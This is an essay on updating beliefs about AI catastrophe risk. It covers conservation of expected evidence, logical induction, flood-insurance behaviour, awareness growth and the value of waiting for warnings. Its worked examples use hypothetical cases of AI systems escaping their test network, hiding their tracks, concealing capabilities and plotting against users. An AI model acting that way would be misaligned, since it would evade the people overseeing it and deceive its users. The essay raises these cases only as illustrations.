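In his 1967 paper *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, the philosopher Ian Hacking looked for rules that such a person could follow. He observed that someone can know A and know that A implies B without knowing B, because she has never put the two together. So he asked only that her credences respect what she knows, rather than every logical truth. A possibility stays open for her until she knows it is false. She may therefore give the digit of π a 10% chance of being a 7, as long as her credences in the ten possible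 digits add up to 100%.

Now suppose she writes a quick program to calculate the digit. She thinks it has an 80% chance of working, and that if it fails it will print a digit at random. It has a 10% chance of printing a 7. If it does, her credence should rise to 82%, which is the 80% chance that the program works plus a tenth of the other 20%. If it prints anything else, her credence should fall to 2%. The average is

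0.1 × 82% + 0.9 × 2% = 8.2% + 1.8% = 10%

Her credence is certain to change when she sees the result of her calculation, even though she observes nothing else, but she expects no change on average. The proof still works because E can be the event that her calculation gives a 7. She only has to assign coherent credences to the possible outcomes of her own thinking, as she would to the outcomes of an experiment.

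Someone who has not thought about AI warnings can correct her estimate without knowing where a week of thinking would take it. Suppose her estimate is 10%, and she thinks the week would be equally likely to leave it at 25% or 5%. The average is 15%, so by her own account 10% is too low, and she can raise it to 15% right away. She would still need the week of thinking to learn which of the two numbers is right, but she can start it without waiting for an incident.

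The π example is unusually easy, though, because there are ten digits and no reason to favour any of them. Nobody has a comparable reason for choosing a starting credence about AI, or for forecasting how more thinking would change it. A person whose forecasts of her future credence don't average out to her current one breaks the rule without noticing, and Hacking's proposal doesn't include a way for her to improve.

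### A market in unproved claims

Garrabrant and colleagues designed an algorithm, logical induction, that does improve. They distinguish two reasons you might be unsure what a computer will print when you know its program. You may not know the input, which you can learn only by observing it, or you may not have worked out what the program does with that input, which you can learn by thinking. Logical induction deals only with the second.

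"Logical Induction" treats credences as prices. Each claim in a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the credence on a certain day is 50%, traders can buy or sell the share that day for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes new theorems. The traders are computer programs that look for mispriced claims, including claims the prover won't settle for a long time.

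*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) summarizes the standard that the prices must meet, which is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit them. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. It exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount.

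If shares paid out only when someone proved a claim, their prices would reflect the chance that the claim could be proved rather than the chance that it was true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction avoids this by checking each trader's budget against every assignment of "true" and "false" that basic logic still allows. A claim that nobody can ever prove or refute can then keep a price between zero and $1.

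To set the prices, the algorithm simulates all the traders, limits their budgets and combines them into a single trader. It then looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most a small amount, whichever claims turn out to be true. The limit is 50 cents on the first day and halves each day after that, so the total gain never exceeds $1.

The counterpart of conservation of expected evidence is a theorem called "No Expected Net Update":

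P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n(P_f(n)(φ_n))

Here φ_n is the nth claim on a list that a program can write out quickly, and f(n) is some day after day n. The left side is the claim's price on day n. The right side is the market's expectation, on day n, of the claim's price on day f(n). The sign ≈ means the gap between the two sides shrinks toward zero as n grows.

A simple trade shows why a gap can't last. Suppose the market keeps pricing new claims at 10 cents, while it charges 15 cents for a contract that will pay whatever the claim costs on the later day. A trader can buy the claim, sell the contract and keep the 5 cents. On the later day, it sells the claim for exactly what it owes on the contract, so it takes no risk. If such gaps kept appearing, its profits would grow forever.

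The trade also shows that the theorem guarantees little about any particular day. The market could make this 5-cent mistake a million times and lose only $50,000, a finite amount, because the standard rules out only mistakes that never stop. The standard also covers only patterns that can be computed quickly, since no trader can bet on a bias that takes too long to find.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. It wastes computing power, may take an enormous time to converge, and doesn't choose what to think about, which the person with 20 warnings must do. The theorem also covers endless lists of logical claims, while AI catastrophe is a single question about the world. The theorem therefore can't prove anything about her 10%, but it suggests a reasonable standard for someone with limited time.

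Being unable to think everything through excuses a bias that would have been hard to find, but not one you have already noticed. Suppose a month of reading technical papers would reveal an error in your picture of how companies train AI. You aren't being irrational if you haven't done that reading. But if you say "I'd be much more worried after an incident, and no less worried without one", you have already found a gap between how worried you are now and how worried you expect to be on average, without having to work through a million combinations.

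*Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* describes learning more about a subject, changing one's mind, and only then realizing that almost any specific fact would have pushed the same way. This is excusable the first time, but someone who has had the experience once with AI can ask in advance the next time whether the details she hasn't looked up would mostly push her in one direction.

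### Carlsmith's cautions

People misuse the rule when they apply it to numbers that nobody thought about, as the questioner does in Carlsmith's example of the potato president. Keeping credences that covered every thought a person might have next would take an impossibly powerful computer. Carlsmith warns against confusing an abstract model of yourself with yourself, but he doesn't think all such numbers are worthless, and he considers the rough probability of an AI catastrophe worth debating.

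Katja Grace suggested that people may also differ from the model because they can hold only some of their evidence in mind at once, and different parts of it come to mind on different days.

Suppose someone starts with odds of catastrophe of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, and knows four independent considerations. Two triple the odds and two cut them to a third, so together they leave her at 10%. But she can think about only two at a time.

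| What she has in mind | Odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Both alarming considerations | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One of each | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Both reassuring considerations | 1 to 81 | 1.2% |

An incident that reminded her of both alarming considerations would put her estimate at 50% even if she learned nothing new from it. Carlsmith wonders whether, on Grace's model, the rule would apply to the average of a person's estimates over time. In this example, if each pair of considerations is equally likely to come to mind, the average is about 15%, which is still too high. She would do better to write down all four considerations and read them before giving an estimate.

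Conversely, someone may find that her credence has risen over two years even though AI has advanced about as she expected, and conclude that she has reasoned badly. Carlsmith points out that she may have picked up other evidence without keeping track of it, such as the rest of the world starting to agree with her.

Carlsmith is also wary of people who use the rule to defend an old estimate. Someone who once gave a tiny probability might distrust a much higher one now, because the 1/x limit made such a large rise almost impossible. But she probably didn't really forecast her later opinions when she gave the old estimate. Carlsmith advises her to admit the mistake, as he does with his own 5%, but also to check whether her earlier self knew something she now overlooks. He suspects that people resist changing their minds more out of embarrassment and group loyalty than out of respect for consistency.

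### Using the rule as a shortcut

Someone without time to study an argument may be tempted to judge it by who made it or what kind of argument it is. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), the researcher Abram Demski describes six errors in using the rule, several of which he had made himself. One is the belief that you can never predict the direction of an update. Others come from using the rule as a shortcut for judging arguments without studying them.

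For example, a test that can never return "no" can still be informative, although people say such tests are worthless. Demski's counterexample is a test for whether he is dreaming. When he is awake, he can look around, think carefully and conclude that he is awake. In a dream, he almost never thinks to do this properly. Suppose he is awake in 90 of 100 moments and completes the test in 30 of them, but never in a dream. Completing the test makes him certain that he is awake. When he doesn't complete it, his chance of being awake is 60 out of 70, or about 86%. The weighted average is 90%, as the theorem requires.

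The rule therefore balances observing E against not observing it:

P(H) = P(O)P(H|O) + P(not-O)P(H|not-O)

where O is the event that you observe E. The alternative to O includes silence, as well as any observation that E is false. This matters for thinking as much as for news. If you spend an evening looking for a flaw in an argument for alarm and find one, you have learned a lot. If you find none, you have learned only that one evening wasn't enough, and your credence should rise by less than it would after a proof that the argument has no flaw.

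Demski also used to think that he should ignore arguments from anyone who chose a conclusion first and then looked for support. He changed his mind because this would mean ignoring a mathematical proof if the mathematician had never tried to prove the opposite. He now recommends estimating how convincing a case you would expect from someone who picks the best evidence, and updating on how the actual case differs. For example, you would expect a campaign group's list of the year's ten worst AI incidents to look bad in any year. If it looks worse than you expected, you should become more worried, and if it doesn't, slightly less worried.

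Very broad categories also cause problems. Someone might notice that people who announce world-changing discoveries are usually wrong, and resolve never to believe that she has made one. Demski grants that this is better than trusting every feeling of having made a discovery, but it stops the person from ever examining the details. A person who badly wants 8 + 8 to be 12 may avoid checking, but if she does check, she will find it hard to get the answer she wants. The same is true of the short sums in this rule, so they are useful to people who don't fully trust their own judgment.

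The last error is to assume that someone who can't give a reason must be wrong. Demski is moderately confident that people often believe things for good reasons they can't put into words, though he doesn't think you have to accept every such claim from a stranger.

### What homeowners do after a flood

Most evidence about foreseeable reactions comes from self-reports. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) instead examines Americans' purchases of flood insurance after floods. Homeowners can consult decades of flood records and maps that show the risk to each property. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so they decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price, and a flood doesn't change it.

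Gallagher followed 10,841 communities from 1990 to 2007, a period with 643 large regional floods. For the years before and after a flood, he compared the number of flood insurance policies per person with the number in the year just before the flood. He controlled for lasting features of each community and for statewide changes in each year. If the year a flood strikes a community is random, the remaining difference is the effect of the flood.

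He found no trend in policies per person before a flood. They rose 8% in the year of the flood and were 9% above the pre-flood level a year later. The effect then faded steadily, and after nine years he could no longer distinguish it from zero. When another flood hit the same place, the pattern repeated.

Someone who uses the whole flood record should raise their estimate of the risk only slightly after another flood. If a county has had 8 floods in 50 years, a simple estimate of the yearly risk is 16%, and a flood the next year raises it to 9 in 51, or 17.6%. But someone who remembers only the last five years, with one flood, would go from 20% to 2 in 6, or 33%. Gallagher tested a more careful version of this model. When it used all 50 years of records and weighted them equally, it generally predicted a smaller jump and a slower decline than the purchases showed. It fitted much better when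 he gave older floods less weight.

Television also raised purchases. In communities that escaped a flood but shared a television market with a flooded one, purchases rose about a third as much as in the flooded communities. Within a market, distance from the flooded community made no difference, although a market can stretch more than 400 miles. People also did not respond more when the flooded area had a flood history like their own, even though that made the news more relevant to them.

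| Explanation for the rise and decline | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Insurance prices changed | Very unlikely, since floods don't affect the rates |
| People learned how costly floods are | Unlikely, since cheap and expensive floods had the same effect |
| New flood defences made people feel safe again | Unlikely, since most large projects were finished before 1980 and the pattern repeats |
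| People weighed the whole flood record equally | Poor fit |
| Residents forgot earlier floods | Fits |
| New residents replaced those who remembered | Fits, with mixed evidence |
| People judged risk by how easily a flood came to mind | Fits |

The study can't separate the last three because Gallagher had only community totals, which don't show whether a household let its policy lapse or sold the house to someone who never bought insurance. Take-up fell faster in growing communities, where more residents are new, but counties with more migration didn't show a significantly different response. He also found that a model in which people learn only from floods that happen while they live in a community could match the pattern without any forgetting.

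The age of the evidence may matter too. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Gallagher contrasts the floods with a cluster of cancer cases that all occurred within three years. An earlier study found that people's reaction to the cancer cases was consistent with full use of the evidence. Homeowners seem less able to use information from many years ago, even when a risk map summarizes it.

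Insurance purchases after a flood don't show whether people worried too little before it or too much after it. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* notes that relatively few people in flood-prone areas have bought insurance voluntarily, and most economists think too few do. But most buyers pay 30–40% more than their expected losses, so going without isn't always foolish. A foreseen jump in worry about AI likewise doesn't show whether people worry too little before the warning or too much after it.

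There are no 50-year records of AI incidents, so people may learn far more from the first incident of a new kind than from the ninth flood in one county, and a large reaction to it could be right. But the flood study gives a reason to distrust a reaction that depends on how much coverage an incident receives, or that wears off in a few years without new evidence.

### A routine that takes ten minutes

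Most people won't make the effort to follow the full procedure for working out today's credence. Someone with little time will catch the largest mistakes by considering a single headline.

1. On three different days, write down your credence in H without looking at the earlier answers.
2. Imagine tomorrow's headline about the incident most likely to change your mind. Write down the credence you would hold after reading it.
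3. Write one sentence saying why.
4. Estimate the chance of seeing such a headline by a set date, and your credence if the date passes without it. Work out the average.
5. If the average falls within the range of your three answers, leave your credence alone.

Suppose someone's three answers are 6%, 8% and 11%. The headline she imagines is that an AI system copied itself out of a laboratory and ran for a week before anyone noticed. She gives this a 30% chance in the next two years, and her estimate would fall to 3% if it didn't happen. If the headline would raise her estimate to 25%, her average is 9.6%. That is within the range of her three answers, so the difference is no bigger than her ordinary day-to-day variation and she can stop. If the headline would raise her estimate to 45%, her average is 15.6%, and the gap is too large to be noise.

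What she does next depends on the sentence she wrote in the third step. If she wrote "it would show that laboratories can't contain these systems", the event would give her new information, so she should check whether it is strong enough evidence for 45%. If she thinks it is, she should raise today's credence to about 16%. If she wrote "nobody is watching these systems closely", she may already believe that, and she can take it into account today whether or not the headline ever appears. If she can't find a reason, she shouldn't dismiss her reaction, since she may have a good reason that she can't yet put into words. She could move her credence part of the way and look for the reason again in a month.

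She should also repeat the exercise with a headline that would reassure her, such as two years of hard testing in which no system tried to escape. Someone who imagines only alarming headlines will tend to find only reasons to raise her credence. (Neither headline helps with incidents that she has never thought of.)

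## Allowing for evidence you cannot describe in advance

Someone who has imagined a headline and written down her numbers can still object that the actual warning won't be the one she imagined. She might have foreseen the incident but not its details. An experience that can't be put into words, such as an hour of conversation with a new system, might change her mind. Or the incident might reveal a possibility she had never formulated. These are different problems for the theorem, although people often lump them together by saying that nobody can predict the future. The theorem applies easily to unforeseen details, less easily to experiences that defy description, and hardly at all to possibilities missing from her list.

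### Incidents with unforeseen details

Suppose her credence in H is 10%, and the warning she has in mind is that an AI system escapes from the network where its developers are testing it. A week has 10,080 minutes, so even if she was sure of the escape, she would have thought it very unlikely to happen at 2:14 on a Tuesday morning. The chance soon drops below one in a billion if the description also includes the name of the engineer on duty and the exact number of files the system copied.

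"An AI system escapes" describes the incident coarsely, and the version with the minute, the engineer and the files describes it more exactly. Every real incident is extremely improbable when described exactly enough, so improbability alone can't be a reason for her to change her mind. An escape at 2:14 on a Tuesday is about 10,000 times less likely than an escape at any time, but that is true whether or not AI will cause a catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio stays the same.

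Other details do change the ratio. Suppose she thinks it would matter whether the system hid what it had done. The table sorts 1,000 equally likely futures.

| What happens | Futures with a catastrophe | Futures without one | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape, tracks hidden | 30 | 54 | 35.7% |
| Escape, tracks not hidden | 30 | 216 | 12.2% |
| No escape | 40 | 630 | 6.0% |

An escape happens in 60 of the 100 futures that end in catastrophe and in 270 of the other 900, so it is twice as probable under H. If she hears only that a system has escaped, her credence should be 60 out of 330, or 18.2%. If she then hears that it hid its tracks, her credence should rise to 35.7%, and if she hears that it didn't, her credence should fall to 12.2%. The system hides its tracks in 84 of the 330 escapes and doesn't in the other 246, and the average of the two credences, weighted by those numbers,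 is again 18.2%.

She therefore doesn't need to foresee the details to set today's credence. Her 18.2% covers every way the escape could happen, including ways she would never have thought of. But when she imagines the escape, she may picture its most frightening version. If she used 35.7% for every escape, she would put today's credence at 15.8% instead of 10%. Picturing the news vividly makes this mistake more likely, so it helps to picture a dull version as well.

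After the incident, she should switch to the most exact description she has, because leaving out a relevant detail discards evidence. She also has to count details that point the other way, since a worried person will notice that the system hid its tracks, while a sceptic will notice that an engineer shut it down within the hour. Almost any detail can look sinister afterward, so she should ask how often a harmless system's failures would include something just as striking.

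### Experiences that no sentence captures

To use Bayes' rule, you need a claim that you have learned is true. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey pointed out that even looking at something doesn't always give you such a claim. In *Superconditioning*, Simon Huttegger illustrates this with a piece of furniture in a dimly lit room. You might become fairly confident, but not certain, that it is green rather than blue, and be unable to say what about its look persuaded you.

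Jeffrey's rule starts from the change in your confidence. Let F be a claim that the experience bears on directly. Then

P_new(H) = P_new(F)P(H|F) + P_new(not-F)P(H|not-F)

Suppose F is the claim that a new AI system is concealing some of what it can do. Before you talk to it, you give F a 20% chance. Your credence in H is 30% if F is true and 5% if it isn't, which makes 10% overall. After an hour of conversation you give F a 60% chance, so your credence in H should rise to 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%, or 20%. You can update this way without being certain of F or knowing which of the system's answers persuaded you, as long as you're confident that the conversation hasn't changed the 30% and 5% figures. Jeffrey held that learning need never make anyone certain of anything, and he called this view radical probabilism.

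His rule takes the rise from 20% to 60% as given. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this "black box learning", because nobody can inspect what happened in between. You may have picked up on a pattern of evasive answers, or you may just have been tired. If the rise had come from learning a sentence, you could check whether the sentence was true and what it supported.

The averaging rule offers a partial check, which Jeffrey, Skyrms and Huttegger have all used. Even if you can't describe the experience, you can describe its effect, such as "my new credence in H will be 40%", and give that claim a probability. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the conversation will leave you at 40%, and that otherwise you will stay at 10%. If you would trust the change, your credence today should be 13%. If you still think 10% is right, you must expect an uneventful conversation to lower your credence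 to 6.7%.

The check applies to all the credences you might end up with, and you can tell very little from the one you actually reach. In 1982 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell worked out when a single change of credences could have come from learning some claim. With a finite number of possibilities, the only requirement is that nothing goes from zero probability to a positive one, so a jump from 10% to 99% passes. Huttegger's result covers a whole set of possible changes and is stricter, because it requires your present credence to be a weighted average of the later ones. If every way the conversation might go would leave you between 15% and 40%, no weights can produce 10%, so the changes can't all be the result of learning.

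A change in credence may pass this test and still be unsound. If your credence were 10%, and it rose to 15% on sunny days and fell to 5% on equally common rainy days, it would still average 10%, even though the weather has no bearing on AI. Huttegger therefore treats the test as necessary for rational learning but not sufficient.

But a change you can't explain isn't necessarily worse than one you can. Skyrms imagined a machine whose engineer can see its probabilities shift but can't read its machine language. At the machine-language level, it may be applying Bayes' rule to ordinary data. Huttegger suggests that people who can't express what they perceived may be in a similar position, with the relevant claims present only below consciousness.

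Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, also requires Reflection for learning of any kind, but only for changes you regard as improvements. For changes for the worse, such as forgetting or getting drunk, he proposes the reverse rule, that you should afterward defer to your earlier beliefs. If you decide the next morning that the system had merely unnerved you, you should go back to 10%. Spohn leaves it to each person to judge which changes are improvements, and grants that hunches and epiphanies are hard cases.

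### When the list of possibilities grows

Awareness growth means considering a possibility for the first time, rather than learning that a known possibility is true. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) give the example of Columbus in *Reverse Bayesianism*. He presumably considered that he might reach India, have to turn back, or sink, but he could not have considered that he would find a new continent.

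The theorem gives no guidance here because its proof starts by dividing H into "H and E" and "H and not-E". If you have never formulated E, you have no credence in it and no conditional credence given it, so the sum has no term for it. Columbus's credences could have satisfied the theorem over a list that left out what happened. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't have revealed the omission, since the probabilities on an incomplete list can also add up to 100%. The 1/x limit on large rises depends on the same average, so it can also fail when the list changes.

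You can't avoid this problem by planning your response. Pettigrew (2022) points out in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* that to plan for a specific new possibility you have to consider it, and then you are already aware of it. He examines a weaker rule, which requires only that your present credence be some weighted average of the ones you might reach. But when your awareness grows, this rule excludes almost nothing, because someone who goes from 10% to 60% after a discovery can always say that a different discovery would have taken her to 5%. With the conversation, you could at least list beforehand the credences you might end up with.

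Karni and Vierø proposed a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for updating once the new possibility has appeared. You add the new possibility and scale the old ones down by a common factor, so that the ratios between them stay the same. This reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, which removes possibilities and scales up the rest. Suppose you had given 60% to a year with a warning and 40% to a quiet year. If you then think of another possibility and give it 20%, the other two become 48% and 32%. The rule doesn't determine the 20%. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine people's first credences either.

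Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) showed that the rule can't be right in general. You are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. You should still think Bob and the landlord equally likely, perhaps at 40% each, with 20% for the other tenant. The chance that the singer is a tenant therefore rises from 50% to 60%.

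In her other case, you are waiting for a fair coin to land, and you assume that tails will show a lion. You then realize that some coins have Stonehenge on that side. The chance of tails stays at 50%, but it is now divided between the lion and Stonehenge. The two cases have the same form, yet the broader claim becomes more probable in only one of them. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will give the right answer in both.

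The same question arises for anyone who discovers a new way that AI could cause a catastrophe. Suppose she got her 10% by adding 6% for a system that escapes human control and 4% for people using AI as a weapon. If she then thinks of a third route, such as institutions gradually handing their decisions to machines, she is in the position of the guest in Bob's flat, and her total should rise. But if she took her 10% from a survey of experts, they may already have had the third route in mind. In that case she is like the person watching the coin, and should only divide the 10% differently. So she has to know how she arrived at her number to tell how the discovery should change it. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) takes a similar approach to Mahtani's cases. It separates the change in what you are aware of from the step of extending your beliefs to it.

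A new possibility can also change how you interpret what you already know. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine that your partner says she has to work late, and you then see her going into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You have observed nothing new, but an affair now seems less probable relative to an ordinary friendship, so the old ratios between probabilities no longer hold. Similarly, someone alarmed by a transcript of an AI system plotting against its users may calm down when it occurs to her that the testers could have asked it to play a villain.

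Pettigrew says that in such cases the old credences can lose their authority. Suppose you gave a credence of one third to each of three positions your friend Jan might hold, liberal, centrist and conservative. You would then have paid £1 for a bet on each position that pays £3 if you are right. At best, the three bets together would break even. When you realize that Jan could be a leftist, you see that you could also have lost £3. You may then ask what you would have believed at the outset if you had known about all four positions, and update that on everything you have learned since. Usually only related credences lose their authority, since a new thought about Jan's politics gives you no reason to revise your estimate of how many white rhinos are left. In Pettigrew's view, no rule of rationality determines when old credences should lose their authority.

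### Giving surprises a row of their own

An older proposal is to put "something else" on the list from the start. The philosopher Abner Shimony called this a catch-all hypothesis in 1970. Someone who expects AI to surprise her can use one without knowing what the surprise will be. Suppose these are her figures for the coming year.

| Outcome | Probability | Credence in H afterward | Contribution (points) |
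|---|---|---|---|
| A warning on her list | 50% | 15% | 7.5 |
| An unlisted surprise | 20% | 25% | 5.0 |
| Quiet | 30% | 4% | 1.2 |

The contributions add up to 13.7%, which should be her credence today. If she left out surprises and scaled up the probabilities of the other two outcomes in proportion, to 62.5% and 37.5%, she would get only 10.9%.

This works because she can already formulate the sentence "something outside my list will happen and bear on the danger." The description is very coarse, but she can give it a probability as she did with the escape. The outcomes must not overlap, so she should decide in advance that a year with both a listed warning and a surprise counts as a surprise. The 25% has to be an average over all possible surprises, including good ones. It would be right, for example, if 60% of surprises would take her to 39% and the rest to 4%.

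An obvious objection is that she made up the 20% and the 25%. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) traces this objection through decades of philosophy. Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of assigning a probability to the catch-all hypothesis, because nobody can tell how the evidence bears on a hypothesis that has no content.

De Canson replies that you can know a good deal about a hypothesis without knowing its content. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, you may have good reason to think it is neither a novel nor a poetry collection, even if you can't say what else it could be. A physicist who has seen many theories fail may expect today's to fail too, without any idea of what will replace them. Hypotheses with names can be just as opaque, since someone with no training in physics understands "supersymmetry" no better than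 "some other theory".

Steele and Stefánsson are less sure that a catch-all makes sense. They argue that you would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities to know what "everything else" covers, and you lack that grasp. But in their book *Beyond Uncertainty* they accept that people can predict that they will become aware of something new, even though they can't predict what. They describe a conservationist who is deciding whether to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus and hasn't considered that the moth might become a pest itself. When Australians released such a moth in the 1920s, it wiped out the cactus, but some other introductions of this kind went badly. Anyone planning a new one can use that record to estimate the chance of a harm they can't yet name.

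The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin likewise based the probability of a catch-all on a person's past experience of limited awareness. For AI, she could look back over ten years and count those in which something she had never considered changed her view of the danger. Two such years would suggest a probability of 20%. Dated notes are better than memory for this, because an incident often seems obvious once it has happened. She could also count how many of the most serious AI incidents since 2023 fit nothing on the list of possible cruxes in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Reading such a list would also move some possibilities out of her surprise row.

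Biologists face a similar problem when they want to know whether the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't seen. In 1953 I. J. Good published a simple estimate of that chance, the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals caught. If she sorted 20 past AI incidents into kinds and found four kinds with only one example each, the next incident would have about a 20% chance of being a new kind. This figure applies to the next incident, not the whole year, and it depends on how finely she sorts the incidents.

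Mahtani's account suggests another source. She points out that you would be astonished to discover another tenant in a small flat you had often visited, but only mildly surprised to find one in what looked like communal accommodation. You had never considered an extra tenant in either place, so the difference must come from attitudes you already held. Our person could try to bring out her attitudes by asking herself how astonished she would be if AI produced no surprises for a year.

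The 25% is harder to support. She can recall how far past surprises moved her, but she may have overreacted to them. Converting the figure into likelihoods is more useful. Her table implies that a surprise has about a 36% chance if AI will cause a catastrophe and a 17% chance if it won't, a ratio of about 2 to 1. She could defend this ratio by arguing that surprises show how poorly developers understand their systems, and that poor understanding makes a catastrophe more likely. But any technology that changes quickly will surprise people. If she thinks surprises would be just as common in a safe future, a surprise should on average leave her credence unchanged, and her total returns to 10.9%.

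The next table shows how much the result depends on the two figures. The other two outcomes keep their credences and share the remaining probability in the same proportion as before.

| Probability of a surprise | Today's credence if a surprise would take her to 10% | If 25% | If 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 13.8% |
| 20% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 16.7% |
| 30% | 10.6% | 15.1% | 19.6% |

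The totals run from 10.6% to 19.6%, so it would be silly for her to insist on the decimal in 13.7%. She could reasonably give a range instead. Deleting the row would still leave her with made-up numbers, because it amounts to assuming either that there will be no surprise or that a surprise would leave her at 10.9%. She has less reason to believe either of those than the figures she deleted. If she thinks a surprise would take her to about 10%, its probability hardly matters.

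With so little evidence behind this row, it is especially important that she settle both figures before she calculates the total.

When a surprise does come, she doesn't have to adopt the 25%. That figure was an average over discoveries she couldn't picture, and the actual discovery might justify 5% or 60%. It might also make her rethink what she would conclude from the warnings on her list, and the table can't account for that.

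### Expecting to change your mind without knowing why

"I can't know what will change my mind" is a weak reply to the argument about expected warnings if the speaker lacks only the details. Her credence after the coarse event already averages over those details, so the argument applies to her in full. It also applies if she expects something she can't describe to change her mind, as long as she can say how probable that is and would trust the result. But she has less reason to trust it, because neither she nor anyone else will be able to examine the evidence.

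If the warning would reveal a possibility she has never thought of, she can account for the chance of a discovery but not for its content. How far the argument still applies depends on what else she says. If she says "something I can't imagine will probably convince me," she already thinks she will probably become more worried, so she should be more worried today unless she also expects to become much less worried if nothing turns up. But if she says "I have no idea what I will come to think," she hasn't said that her view is likely to change or in which direction, and neither follows from the theorem.

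Such a discovery can also justify a larger jump than her earlier credences allowed, without showing that she was irrational before. But she should be able to name the possibility missing from her list. If she can say only that the incident made the danger feel real, her list was probably complete, and she could have given that danger its proper weight beforehand.

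## Choosing between acting now and waiting for the warning

Someone can set her credence correctly today and still sensibly plan to wait for a warning before acting. The theorem concerns only what she should believe, and the right action also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how much money and effort it would take to prevent one, and what she could still do later.

Suppose her credence in H is 12%. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a warning, which would raise her credence to 35%. Without a warning, it would fall to about 2.1%. These numbers are consistent because the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, contribute 10.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which add up to 12. A catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units, and a precaution that removes the whole risk would mean a loss of 10.

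### The price of waiting

If she never takes the precaution, her expected cost is 12% of 100, or 12. If she takes it today, she pays 10 and has no further risk. So if she had to make a final decision today, she should take it. Accounting for the warning could have changed that decision, because at an offhand credence of 8%, her expected cost without the precaution would have been 8, which is less than the 10 she would pay for it.

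But she can also wait, and take the precaution only if the warning comes.

| What happens | Probability | Cost of the precaution | Remaining risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning occurs | 30% | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| The warning does not occur | 70% | 0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Waiting has a total expected loss of 4.5, less than half the loss from acting today. If no warning comes, which has a 70% chance, she avoids a loss of 10 by accepting an expected loss of only 2.1.

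Now suppose that by the time the warning comes, the precaution would remove only 40% of the risk. It would still be worth taking, since it would cost 10 and remove 14 of the 35. But the other 21 would remain, so her expected cost is

0.3 × (10 + 21) + 0.7 × 2.1 = 9.3 + 1.5 = 10.8

That is more than 10, so she should act today.

Her credence is 12% in both cases, and she expects the same warning. A friend could persuade her that she should already be more worried without showing that she should already be taking precautions. Having a good reason to delay a precaution doesn't justify lowering her credence in the meantime. She needs the 12% to work out whether waiting is too risky.

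### Evidence that costs nothing

A theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 explains why waiting can be worth so much. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything she knows about the race to one based only on the jockey. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's answer. If more evidence is free, you should expect to do at least as well by looking first as by choosing straight away. Someone who looks first can pick the best action for each thing she might see, while someone who chooses straight away has to pick one action for all of them. In the example, where a lower number is better, the comparison is

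choosing now: the smaller of 10 and 12 = 10

choosing after the news: 0.3 × (the smaller of 10 and 35) + 0.7 × (the smaller of 10 and 2.1) = 4.5

(Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.)

The news is therefore worth 5.5 to her. It would be worth nothing if it couldn't change what she did. For example, if the precaution cost 1, she would take it whether or not the warning came, and if it cost 40, she would refuse it either way.

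In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow point out that "free" evidence must require no time, money or missed opportunities. The proof also assumes that looking doesn't affect the events on which your success depends. Waiting for an AI warning can violate both conditions, because companies keep building stronger systems in the meantime. When the late precaution removes only 40% of the risk, she loses 6.3 by waiting (30% of the 21 that remains), which is more than the 5.5 the news is worth.

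Ahmed and Salow also argue that free evidence can do harm when you can't tell exactly what you have seen. Imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions, which you can judge only to within one position. For 60 cents you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 53 and you glance at it, you can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you bet on even and lose. This happens wherever the hand points, so you would do better not to look. As with the word puzzle, not everyone accepts this description of the evidence. But anyone who expects to misread a warning in a predictable way has a similar reason to decide beforehand how to respond.

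### Choices that can't be undone

Economists studying land found a related reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible decisions, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated their model.

Suppose you can build on a wetland this year or next, and once you build, the wetland is gone. From next year on, the buildings would be worth 60. The wetland would be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and you will find out which before next year's decision. If you compare averages, building wins by 60 to 50. But if you wait, you can keep the wetland when it turns out to be worth 100 and build when it doesn't, for an average of 80. The 20 you gain is the option value of waiting:

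option value = E[max(preserve, build)] − max(E[preserve], E[build]) = 80 − 60

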